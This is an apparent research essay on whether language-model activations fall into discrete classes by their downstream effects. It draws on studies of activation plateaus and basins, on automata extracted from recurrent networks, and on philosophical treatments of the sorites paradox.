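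Chalupka and colleagues also ran k-means on the temperature maps with 4 to 16 groups, and it never matched the official definition better than their own method did. K-means groups maps that look alike, whereas their method groups maps that have the same relation to the winds, so disagreement between the two is not a sign of instability here. They illustrate this with two independent variables, each with values in two separate ranges. K-means should find two groups in each variable, but their method finds one state, because knowing one variable tells us nothing about the other.

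They also shuffled the data in time, which destroys any relation between winds and temperatures, and again set the number of states to four. The table gives the probability of each temperature state (T1 to T4) for each wind state (W1 to W4).

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| W2 | 0.083 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| W3 | 0.084 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| W4 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

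Chalupka and colleagues treat the four rows as equal, so the method in effect finds a single wind state, which is correct. They then say there are three or four temperature states, depending on whether 0.25 is close enough to 0.27 to merge the last two columns.

The number of states in the table depends on the tolerance. If two rows or two columns count as nearly the same when no entry differs by more than ε, then ε = 0.02 gives one wind state and four temperature states, and ε = 0.03 gives one wind state and three temperature states. At ε = 0.015, near-equality is not transitive, although the example was not designed to show this. W3 is nearly the same as W1, and W1 as W4, but W3 and W4 differ by 0.02 in the third column. More data would make the estimates more precise, but the researcher would still have to choose ε.

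Consecutive maps share six of their seven days, so two random subsamples would contain near-copies of the same weeks, and their results would agree too easily. Chalupka and colleagues note that El Niño and La Niña return every three to seven years, so 36 years contain roughly five to twelve cycles. A fair test would resample whole years. Similarly, when several of a language model's activations come from each prompt, a fair test would resample whole prompts.

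Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of the study. The data are observational, so the states describe what the winds predict and may not describe what would happen if someone changed the winds. Sea temperatures also affect the winds, and the Causal Coarsening Theorem, which links observational cells to causal ones, covers only systems without such feedback.

The other limit is that the network predicts averages, and equal averages don't imply equal distributions. Suppose one wind pattern always occurs with normal sea temperatures, and another occurs equally often with seas 2°C warmer and 2°C colder than normal. The averages are the same, so the method would merge the two patterns. The method uses averages anyway because estimating full distributions over maps is so difficult. This problem doesn't arise for a language model's next token. If we code each token as a vector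 with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the average vector is the list of token probabilities, so equal averages mean equal distributions.

### Choosing the number of states elsewhere

In their earlier work with simulated neurons, Chalupka and colleagues merged two clusters when the KL divergence between their effects fell below a threshold, but they add that when few clusters remain, grouping them by hand works best in practice. The four true classes in that simulation had clearly different effects, so a wide range of thresholds should give the same grouping. Without such gaps, the number of states would depend on the threshold.

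The social-science study by Huang and colleagues also set the number of macro-states by hand. They say the method aims to find the best number without supervision, but they chose k-means because it let them control the number and made the results easier to display. One of their data sets, from an American job-training experiment, records each participant's age, education, treatment and change in income. They show partitions of it into two, three and four clusters. A cluster of mostly untreated people persists across all three partitions, while the other clusters split.

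That cluster was much less robust to another choice. The effect is a change in income, which is continuous, so Huang and colleagues also tried sorting incomes into bins before running the method. With ten bins and four clusters, the all-untreated cluster disappeared. They then tried thirteen numbers of bins, from 10 to 435, and recorded the lowest share of treated people in any cluster. The all-untreated cluster reappeared, bringing that share to zero, only with 218 and 435 bins. The lowest share was 31% with 262 bins and 33% with 392. They attribute this inconsistency to randomness in the algorithm and conclude that the cluster becomes more likely to appear as the number of bins grows. Two appearances out of thirteen are weak evidence for that. Repeating each setting with many random starts would show how much of the variation comes from the bins.

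Huang and colleagues' second data set comes from an experiment that gave people free subscriptions to either the *Washington Post* or the *Washington Times* and then measured their political views. They replaced the participants' background characteristics with cluster labels, using 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 clusters. The estimated effect of the *Post* stayed between −0.065 and −0.074, where negative values mean more liberal views. The estimate for the *Times* ranged from −0.002 to 0.011. The standard errors were about 0.047, so none of these estimates differs clearly from zero.

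The experiment assigned the newspapers at random, so the estimated effect of the *Post* should be about the same however we group the participants. A steady estimate is therefore not evidence for the clusters. A better check would compare the clusters themselves, for instance with the adjusted Rand index between repeated runs.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Researchers faced a similar problem with recurrent neural networks well before activation patching. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state vector after each symbol. If we divide the hidden states into cells, and each symbol moves all the members of a cell into the same next cell, then the cells are the states of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Researchers have extracted such automata to describe what a network has learned. The standard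 objection is that the automaton may reflect how the observer divided the hidden states rather than how the network works.

This can happen, for example, in a network with a single hidden number h that starts at 0. The network reads a string of bits, replacing h with h/2 after a 0 and with (h + 1)/2 after a 1, so h stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose we cut this range in half. Reading a 0 puts h in the lower half and reading a 1 puts it in the upper half, whatever h was before. This gives an automaton with two states, one for each value of the last bit. Cutting the range into quarters gives four states, one for each combination of the last two bits.

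Cutting the range of h into thirds gives a counter with three positions. Reading a 1 moves any h in the bottom third to the middle third and any h in the middle third to the top third, while any h in the top third stays there. Reading a 0 does the reverse. The counter is in the middle after both 110 and 001, but the two-state automaton puts these strings in different states.

Both automata describe the same network without error. Checking that an extracted automaton is consistent with the network therefore doesn't show that its states reflect the network rather than the choice of grid. Repeating the extraction on new strings wouldn't help, since each grid gives the same automaton every time.

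Which machine is right depends on the effect we measure. Suppose the network outputs h as its probability of answering "yes". Any two different values of h then have different effects, so exact effect equivalence gives each reachable value its own cell, and no finite automaton is exact. The partition into halves groups together probabilities almost 0.5 apart, and the partition into thirds groups together probabilities up to about 0.33 apart.

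If the output is instead a definite answer, "yes" when h is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise, the current answer depends only on the last bit. Every later answer depends only on the bits still to come. Two hidden states therefore have the same effect for every possible continuation exactly when both are at least 0.5 or both are below it. The two-state automaton is the only correct minimal one, and the counter is wrong because its middle position contains both "yes" and "no" states.

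## Do language models have gaps between classes of effect?

Experiments on language models have found sharp changes in output between broad classes of activation. But near-equality can sort activations into separate classes only if the space between those classes is empty, which the experiments haven't shown. A sharp change makes it more likely that there is a gap wider than the tolerance, but doesn't guarantee it.

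### Stable regions

Janiak and colleagues measured how a model's output changes on the way from one activation to another. They ran two prompts and saved the activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token. They then patched 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them into the run on the first prompt:

x(α) = A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1

For each point they recorded d(α), the L2 distance between the resulting last-layer activation and the one from the unpatched run. They plotted the relative distance d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1.

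One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the curves for this pair and two similar ones stayed nearly flat, jumped, and nearly flattened again. When the prompts were closer in meaning, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the curve was almost a straight line. Janiak and colleagues call the flat zones stable regions. Small changes to the activation hardly alter the output inside these regions, but they alter it a lot at the edges.

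They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It was close to a straight line in models with random weights and grew steeper during training. The effect was weaker but still clear when they patched after the seventh layer instead of the first. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

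### A steep curve is not a gap

Dividing by d(1) hides the size of the change. If d(1) is smaller than the tolerance, a straight line means that A and B have nearly the same effect. If d(1) is much larger, a straight line means that the effect changes steadily from A to B, as an ε-chain requires, with each of the 49 steps covering about 2% of the total. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably share a stable region, but the shape of the curve can't distinguish these two cases.

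They also sorted pairs of book extracts by the steepest slope of their curves. Pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 (a straight line has a slope of 1) consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. Two prompts that end in "the" probably have similar activations after one layer, so d(1) may be small for them. Reporting d(1) would show whether it is.

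A steep curve doesn't show a gap either. Suppose the relative distance follows an S-shaped logistic curve whose steepest slope is 10. The middle 90% of the change then takes up about 15% of the path. If 1,000 real activations lay evenly along the path, about 147 would have effects in that middle range. At a tolerance of a tenth of the total change, the whole set would almost certainly form one unbroken chain. The steepness makes intermediate effects rarer, but a gap would appear only if too few real activations lay in that part of the path.

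A path that interpolates between activations can't contain a gap, because it is connected and the output changes continuously along it. Gaps can occur only between activations that a model produces on real prompts, and most of the interpolated points may not be among those.

A steep change in effect along the straight path between two activations doesn't rule out a more gradual path between them. On the prompt about the house, one could try to get from "very" to "in" through "quite", "rather" and many other words, with a small change in effect at each step.

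Sampling random pairs is also a poor way to look for chains. Among 1,000 activations there are 499,500 possible pairs, and as few as 999 links can connect all the activations. In that case, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about two links, and the rest would mostly be pairs with clearly different effects.

### Where the plateaus come from

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) first reported these flat zones, which they called activation plateaus, in *Interim research report*. They rotated an early activation of GPT-2 small in a random direction, keeping its length fixed. When they started from a real activation, the KL divergence between the original and changed outputs barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. The divergence rose immediately when they started from a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

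Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a prediction about superposition, the theory that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, with each feature as a direction in activation space. The directions then overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A network that computes with such features should need some way to remove the noise, called error correction, which should also reduce the effect of small random changes to the activations. They warn that there may be trivial explanations, and that the plateau result only shows that GPT-2 is weird "if you go off distribution".

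The measure can also make a curve look flatter than it is. For small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in probability. Suppose the probability of "Paris" rises steadily from 0.5:

| P("Paris") | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| KL divergence of the first output from this one, in nats | 0 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.511 |

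The second row is a straight line, while the third starts out nearly flat and then climbs. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence gave a step-like curve even when they made a linear change right before the output matrix, with no layers left to correct it. When they used L2 distance at the last layer instead, the part of the curve before the jump was a straight line whose slope varied from case to case. So the output drifts slowly inside a plateau, and a wide enough plateau could contain activations whose effects differ by more than the tolerance.

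Janiak and colleagues found the jump with L2 distance, so it doesn't depend on KL divergence. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced it through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little and sharpened the boundary between them. A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Holding the output of the feed-forward blocks constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention output constant made little difference. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

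In their experiments, the interpolated points start out evenly spaced, but the layers pull them towards the two ends, so only a few remain near the boundary. This is the best reason to expect gaps in practice. If each of 30 layers stretched distances at the boundary by a factor of 1.5, the total stretch would be about 190,000, and a large sample of real activations might contain none in between.

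The slopes that Janiak and colleagues report are far smaller than that. A slope of 10 over the 23 remaining layers of Qwen2-0.5B means that each layer stretches the boundary, on average, about 1.1 times as much as it stretches the path as a whole. The interpolation experiments also keep the rest of the prompt fixed. On real text, the attention blocks keep adding information from other tokens, and some of it may push an activation back towards a boundary.

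### Basins in larger models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed study of this question in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle that passes through two real activations, keeping its length constant, then fed each point through several layers and measured how fast the output changed. Each real activation lay in a basin where the output changed slowly, and between the two basins was a zone of faster change, which they call a velocity barrier. Pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually shared one basin.

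Barrier height alone could separate real pairs from synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, ranged from 0.938 to 0.996.

Some basins match differences in behaviour that a researcher might want to use as a macro-variable. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and those from compliant responses in another. Moving the activation of the first response token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?" English, Chinese and Greek text each had a basin too.

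Finlayson and colleagues used the language basins to improve steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They moved each English activation to the slowest point of the next basin in the Chinese direction, instead of moving all activations by the same tuned amount. On web text, which they had not used for tuning, the change raised the share of Chinese next tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%. This modest gain is evidence that the basins are not just a feature of the plots.

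These results are stronger evidence for gaps between languages, or between refusal and compliance, than anything in the earlier work. But real activations can still lie within a velocity barrier, which is a region where the output changes quickly. Finlayson and colleagues tested 128 randomly chosen pairs per comparison, which are unlikely to be near neighbours. They leave very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, for future work, and say that these may lie on a low-dimensional manifold (a smooth curve or surface). These similar activations are the most likely to form the links of a chain.

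There is also some evidence from many real activations at once. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) clustered the activations of Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Agreement between the clusters and the model's answers, measured by the adjusted Rand index, jumped between layers 23 and 24. When an intervention removed the clusters at that point, they came back about five layers later and the model's final accuracy was largely unchanged, so the clusters weren't necessary at that particular layer.

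Multiple-choice questions are a favourable case, because the format allows only a few answers. The adjusted Rand index also doesn't measure how far apart the clusters are, so two clusters that touch can match the model's answers perfectly if the border between them is in the right place.

### Are some directions special?

If plateaus come from error correction, a model should respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several features. Heimersheim and Mendel at first seemed to have found something like this in GPT-2, because activations left the plateau sooner when moved towards another real activation than when moved towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving from x towards y adds y but also removes x, and removing the original activation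 has a large effect by itself. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, real and random activations gave almost the same result. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in this finding.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a more careful test in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated 33 feature directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages by contrasting activations. For gender, for example, they took the difference between the average activations of sentences such as "He ran home" and matching sentences such as "She ran home".

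They then rotated an activation at an early layer towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. For each they found the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation that changes the second-to-last layer by more than a threshold. Let u and v be the parts of the rotation along the two directions at the moment the plateau breaks, each divided by the amount needed when rotating along that direction alone. They fitted the results with a curve called a superellipse:

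uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, so a mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled size as either direction alone. If p is greater than 2, the curve bulges outward, and a mixture must be larger to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, the curve approaches a square, which would mean that each direction has an independent threshold. The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

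| Type of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |

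The first three types are candidates for real features, and the last three are controls. The contrast directions also gave exponents above 2 in the other five models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a toy network they built with known features, the true feature directions gave values of p between 3 and 3.4.

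The effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along either one alone to break the plateau. At p = 2.3 it has to be about 5% larger, compared with 41% if the thresholds were independent. A preliminary search for the directions with the highest p turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

For macro-variables, this means plateaus are wider in some directions than in others, and part of the difference reflects what the model represents. Plateaus in Gemma-2-9B also suggest that the Gemma exception Janiak and colleagues reported may depend on the model version or the method. The result doesn't show that anything separates one plateau from the next, because each test starts from a single activation and measures where its plateau ends.

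### No single threshold fits every direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, based on how strongly the model responds to random ones, but abandoned it because the responses varied too much. Measured by KL divergence, the model's strongest response to a direction was up to about 70 times its weakest. Directions with the weakest responses never reached the threshold, while those with the strongest crossed it after a tiny rotation. So they gave each pair of directions its own threshold, equal to half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

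The choice between these two kinds of threshold matters when we turn plateaus into cells. Suppose the largest KL divergence we can produce is 0.02 nats along one direction and 1.4 nats along another, 70 times as much.

With a single tolerance of 0.1 nats, moving along the first direction never leaves the cell, while moving along the second soon does. This is what effect equivalence requires, because changes along the first direction barely affect the output. But the cell therefore extends much farther along the first direction than the second, so distance in activation space is a poor guide to which activations belong to it.

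With a threshold of half the maximum, the edge is at 0.01 nats in the first direction and 0.7 nats in the second. Two activations 0.6 nats apart could share a plateau, while two others 0.015 nats apart would not. A macro-variable built this way would be ambiguous in some places and needlessly detailed in others.

A relative threshold also gives an edge whether or not there is a plateau, because any continuous curve that starts at zero, even a straight line, passes through half of its maximum. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked that halving or doubling the threshold left p above 2, which supports their conclusion about the shape of the boundary, but the boundary's position still depends on the threshold.

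### Robustness to noise and differences between real activations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations of plateaus. Plateaus might be a learned robustness, with broad basins of attraction unrelated to correcting errors in features. Or real activations might lie on a manifold, with later layers pushing small departures back onto it. They argue that their exponents would still show that the model treats some directions differently, whichever explanation is right.

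The manifold explanation would weaken the case for gaps. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 7% of the length of a random direction lies along a given 20-dimensional surface. A random perturbation therefore points almost entirely off the surface, and a model that corrects such perturbations would show a plateau around every real activation, even if the effect changed steadily along the surface from one real activation to the next.

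Some concepts seem to lie on curves. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each weekday and found that the averages formed a near-circular loop in the two directions that capture the most variation. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and did the same for months, letters and ages. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the loop, while the curve goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. An interpolation experiment that uses only the straight line could find a sharp jump in effect and miss a route through activations that the model produces.

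Weekdays come in seven separate values, but temperature and colour vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studied both in the same model. For example, it sorted activations into 5 to 10 bins by temperature and patched in points between the averages of neighbouring bins. Real prompts can mention 68, 69 or 70 degrees, so the activations for temperature probably don't have wide gaps.

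Words are discrete, but a model can also respond in a graded way to blends of them. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) blended the input vectors of two words. The model still treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but whether it treated that animal as one that meows depended on the proportions. Blends of logical operators behaved like "fuzzy" operators, with truth values between true and false. No real prompt contains these blends, so the results show only that intermediate effects are possible.

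Gaps are more plausible for some variables than for others. A text is usually in either English or Chinese, and a response usually either refuses or complies, so few real activations may lie in between. Variables such as temperature, certainty or politeness come in degrees, so wide gaps between their effects are unlikely.

### Counting activations near the boundary

The direct way to test for a gap is to count how many real activations have effects between two classes. None of these experiments included that count.

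Patching a token's input vector into the last position is the same as running the prompt with that token at the end, so a complete count of the input vectors' effects is possible. For OLMo, 50,280 short runs, one for each real token, would give every possible effect for one prompt. Comparing them all would take about 1.26 billion pairwise distances, which is manageable. The results would show, without sampling error, whether near-equality is transitive for that prompt at any given tolerance.

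No patching is necessary at the last layer, because the activation at the last position determines the next-token probabilities there by itself. Its effect is the model's ordinary prediction on the prompt it came from. A gap between "Paris" and "Rome" seems unlikely, because it would mean that no prompt leads to an even mixture of the two, and a prompt can describe a letter that came from one city or the other without saying which.

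The layers in between need a sample of activations, and the following procedure would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Fix the prompt, the layer, the token position, the measure of difference and the tolerance.
2. Save activations from many other prompts, including sets of prompts that differ by a single word, since random text rarely supplies near neighbours.
3. Patch in each activation and record its effect.
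4. Use half of the prompts to find the classes and the boundary between them, then count how many activations from the other half have effects in between.

Testing for a gap requires a large sample. Suppose that 1% of activations have intermediate effects, spread evenly over a range of 0.8 in the probability of "Paris". With 32 intermediate activations, the widest space between neighbouring effects averages about 0.10, so linking the two classes at a tolerance of 0.10 takes roughly 3,200 activations in total. If only 0.01% were intermediate, it would take about 320,000. A study with 1,000 activations would probably find a gap in both cases, even though neither has one. Reporting the share of activations between the classes, with a confidence interval, is therefore more informative, because that share doesn't depend on sample size.

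## What does the sorites paradox say about drawing the boundary?

When activations with intermediate effects link two classes, any boundary between the classes has to separate two activations with nearly the same effect. Philosophers know this problem as the sorites paradox, which is about heaps of grain. One grain doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no number of grains makes a heap. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap, and philosophers usually credit the paradox to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC.

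### The paradox in thirteen activations

Suppose a model has two possible answers, and thirteen activations give "Paris" probabilities that fall from 0.98 to 0.02 in steps of 0.08. A researcher wants to define a class of "Paris activations", those that represent the city as Paris. With a tolerance of 0.10, the argument runs as follows.

1. The activation at 0.98 is a Paris activation.
2. If one activation is a Paris activation and another has nearly the same effect, the other is a Paris activation too.
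3. Each of the thirteen activations has nearly the same effect as the next.
4. Therefore, the activation at 0.02 is a Paris activation.

The conclusion is absurd, because that activation makes the model answer "Rome" 98% of the time. The first premise is hard to dispute and the third is arithmetic, so the second, the tolerance premise, is the most suspect. Anyone who puts activations in the same class because their effects are nearly equal relies on this premise. It would be harmless if it required exactly equal effects, because every activation in the chain would then have the same effect as the first.

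The argument also works in reverse. The activation at 0.02 isn't a Paris activation, so by the same premise neither is the one at 0.10, and so on up to 0.98. A class that obeys the tolerance premise must therefore contain all thirteen activations or none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* includes a third version that reaches the opposite conclusion. The first activation in the row is in the class and the last isn't, so there must be a neighbouring pair somewhere with one in the class and one outside it. Beall, in *Vague Intensions*, describes the conflict as "Utility demands cutoffs; Tolerance prohibits cutoffs." A label is useful only if it marks a real distinction, so it has to stop applying somewhere.

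Some philosophers respond to the paradox with the drastic conclusion that there are no heaps and no bald people. The equivalent here is to have no classes and report each activation's effect. That works for thirteen probabilities, but it leaves distributions over 50,000 tokens unsummarised.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we cannot know. On this view the tolerance premise is false, because it fails for one pair of neighbours. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, thinks that how speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complex for anyone to work out where the boundary lies.

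He also explains why the premise seems true. Our knowledge of such things is inexact, so we can know that an object is blue only if all objects of very slightly different colours are blue as well. Van Rooij writes this as a weaker tolerance premise: if we *know* that x is a Paris activation, and y has nearly the same effect, then y is a Paris activation. We can't chain this version, because it lets us conclude that y is a Paris activation but not that we know it, which we would need in order to apply the premise again to y's neighbour.

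If the hidden boundary lay between 0.50 and 0.42, we could know that the activation at 0.58 was a Paris activation, because both its neighbours would be too. We couldn't know this about the activation at 0.50, because its neighbour at 0.42 would not be a Paris activation.

Some classes in interpretability have a sharp boundary, but measurement error leaves it uncertain which side an activation is on. Suppose a researcher defines a class as the activations after which the model refuses more than half the time, and estimates each rate from 10,000 sampled answers. The boundary is exactly 0.5, but an activation with an estimated rate of 0.503 could have a true rate above or below it. More samples would reduce the number of uncertain cases, whereas more measurement would not settle the borderline cases of "heap".

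Epistemicism is much less plausible for the boundary of "Paris activation" itself. Millions of speakers have used the word "heap", and their usage might fix its boundary, but one researcher coined "Paris activation" last week. Unless the network's behaviour changes abruptly somewhere along the row, only the researcher's decision could place the boundary at 0.46 rather than 0.54.

Delia Graff Fara's version of the view gives more weight to such decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a word's boundary depends on what matters to the speaker at the time. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the garden won't distinguish between two trees of almost the same height, because doing so would take more effort than it is worth. The two trees count as the same for present purposes, so if one is tall, the other is too. The boundary shifts with the speaker's attention,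 so it never falls between the two similar trees being compared.

A researcher who sets a tolerance also trades off effort against precision. But the written tolerance stays the same while we inspect each pair, so we don't need a boundary that moves.

### Many acceptable boundaries

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, holds that "heap" is vague because speakers have never settled exactly where it stops applying. There are many acceptable ways to draw the boundary. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise.

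Suppose we accept any cut-off from 0.40 to 0.60 for "Paris activation" and count activations at or above the cut-off as members. We should then assert only what holds for every accepted cut-off. The activations from 0.98 down to 0.66 are always members, and those from 0.34 down never are. We should not say whether the three at 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42 are members. We can still say that if the one at 0.42 is a Paris activation, so is the one at 0.50, since every cut-off that includes the first also includes the second. The stability checks on the seven activations follow the same rule when they list the pairs that share a cell in every admissible partition.

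The tolerance premise comes out false because every cut-off separates some pair of neighbours. But different cut-offs separate different pairs. A cut-off of 0.60 falls between 0.66 and 0.58, while one of 0.40 falls between 0.42 and 0.34. So it is true that the class ends somewhere, but not true of any particular pair that the class ends there.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Van Rooij points out that in classical logic, if "A or B" is true, at least one of A and B is true, whereas supervaluationism allows "A or B" to be true when neither is. This is only mildly odd for a researcher, who might ordinarily report that every acceptable partition splits some pair of near activations, but that the partitions don't all split the same pair.

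A stronger objection is that we replaced one sharp boundary with two, at the ends of the range from 0.40 to 0.60. The activation at 0.66 is now definitely a Paris activation, while the one at 0.58, which has nearly the same effect, is undecided. It's unclear why the range should end at 0.60 rather than 0.59 or 0.68. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. Supervaluationism makes a researcher's claims more cautious, but the researcher still has to choose where the boundaries go.

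Van Rooij also reports an objection from Michael Dummett, who argued that vague words exist because we can't draw sharp lines, even if we want to. His objection doesn't apply to activations, since a computer can sort any number of them using a cutoff of 0.50.

Diana Raffman argues that vague words have no boundaries, only stopping places. In a series of ages from 90 down to 50, a competent speaker has to stop saying "old" at some point, but can stop at 70, 67, 65 or 63.5 without making a mistake. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, similarly holds that in some cases a competent speaker can go either way. Raffman suggests that we accept the tolerance premise because we confuse it with the true rule that any difference in how we treat two near neighbours must be arbitrary.

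Her critics object that this makes truth relative to an arbitrary choice even after we fix the speaker, time, purpose and the rest of the context. The objection is much weaker if the choice is explicit. One study might count five of the thirteen activations as Paris activations with a cut-off of 0.60, and another might count eight with a cut-off of 0.40. Both counts are right, and a reader who knows the cut-offs can see why they differ.

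### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic lets a sentence be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In our example, the probability of "Paris" is a natural choice for the degree to which an activation is a Paris activation. In one standard system, "if A then B" has a degree of 1 when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise 1 minus the difference between their degrees. The conditional for each step along the row then has a degree of 0.92. "If the activation at 0.98 is a Paris activation, so is the one at 0.82" has a degree of 0.84, and the conditional from the first activation to the last has a degree of 0.04. The tolerance premise seems true because each of its instances is almost true, and the argument fails because the small losses add up.

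This is the drift bound in logical form. It locates the error well, but it doesn't give us classes, because the degree of membership is just the effect renamed. Halpern, in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, objects to degrees of truth for a different reason, that nobody can say where a number such as 0.3 comes from. Here we do know, because the network computes it.

### Steps that we can take but not chain

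The responses so far give up the tolerance premise in its full form. Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, developing a proposal by van Rooij, keep it and change the logic. They start from an ordinary sharp division, for example one that puts the activations from 0.98 to 0.50 in the class and the rest outside, and define two further ways for a sentence to be true:

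- x is *tolerantly* a Paris activation if at least one activation with nearly the same effect as x is in the class.
- x is *strictly* a Paris activation if every activation with nearly the same effect as x is in the class.

Every activation has the same effect as itself, so any activation that is strictly a Paris activation is in the class, and any activation in the class is tolerantly a Paris activation. Negation switches between the two standards, so x is tolerantly *not* a Paris activation whenever it isn't strictly one. The table compares these classifications with the supervaluationist ones for activations near the boundary.

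| P("Paris") | Any cut-off from 0.40 to 0.60 | Cut-off at 0.50, tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Paris activation | Strictly a Paris activation |
| 0.58 | Undecided | Strictly a Paris activation |
| 0.50 | Undecided | Borderline |
| 0.42 | Undecided | Borderline |
| 0.34 | Not a Paris activation | Strictly not a Paris activation |

The borderline activations are tolerantly Paris activations and also tolerantly not Paris activations. Cobreros and colleagues accept that some contradictions are tolerantly true, and they relate this to experiments on how people judge borderline cases.

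The tolerance premise now holds tolerantly for every pair, because if x is strictly a Paris activation, anything near x is tolerantly one. It even holds across two steps, since the activation at 0.58 is strictly a Paris activation and the one at 0.42 is tolerantly one. It fails at the third step, because the activation at 0.34 isn't a Paris activation by any standard.

The paradox disappears if we require premises to be strictly true but accept conclusions that are only tolerantly true. Each step of the argument is then valid, but we can't chain the steps, because a conclusion that is only tolerantly true can't be a premise for the next step. In *Tolerant reasoning*, Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2021) describe tolerance on this approach as something we may appeal to once but not repeatedly. They add that every classically valid argument stays valid.

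This matches good experimental practice. A researcher who has patched in one activation can assume that its near neighbours have almost the same effect, but shouldn't reason from those neighbours to their neighbours without patching again. The label also keeps a definite meaning, because any activation that is tolerantly a Paris activation gives "Paris" a probability within one tolerance of the cut-off, so at least 0.40 here, however long the chain it belongs to.

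The 2021 paper also considers treating tolerance as a default. We could then follow the chain until we meet contrary evidence, such as a measurement showing that an activation further along isn't a Paris activation. That may suit everyday talk about tall people, but it suits activations badly because it would label every unmeasured activation in the chain by default, even though a single forward pass would show whether any given label was right.

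Neither approach determines where the first sharp division should go. If we move it up one place, so that the class ends at 0.58, the borderline activations become those at 0.58 and 0.50. Strict–tolerant logic gives rules for reasoning once someone has drawn a line.

### Labels that need a gap

Contextualists say that the similarity between two things depends on what else we are considering. Hans Kamp proposed in 1981 that each instance of the tolerance premise is true in its own context, although they are not all true in any single context.

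One way to work this out is to call two things alike in a context if nothing in that context distinguishes them, even indirectly. If the context contains only the activations at 0.50 and 0.42, the two count as alike. Adding the one at 0.34 distinguishes them, because it is near the second but not the first. This relation is transitive, which blocks the paradox, but it groups very few activations together. In the full row of thirteen, every pair has a third activation that distinguishes it, so each activation gets its own class. In the earlier set of seven, only the activations at 0.70 and 0.78 share a class.

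Haim Gaifman's contextual logic instead restricts the comparison class, the set of things a predicate is being used to sort. Using the predicate makes sense only if it separates the members of that class clearly, so that the last thing to which it applies and the first to which it doesn't differ by more than the tolerance. Gaifman asserts the tolerance premise only for such classes, where it is true. Van Rooij, who has pursued the same idea in other papers, notes that the sorites arises exactly when no such gap exists.

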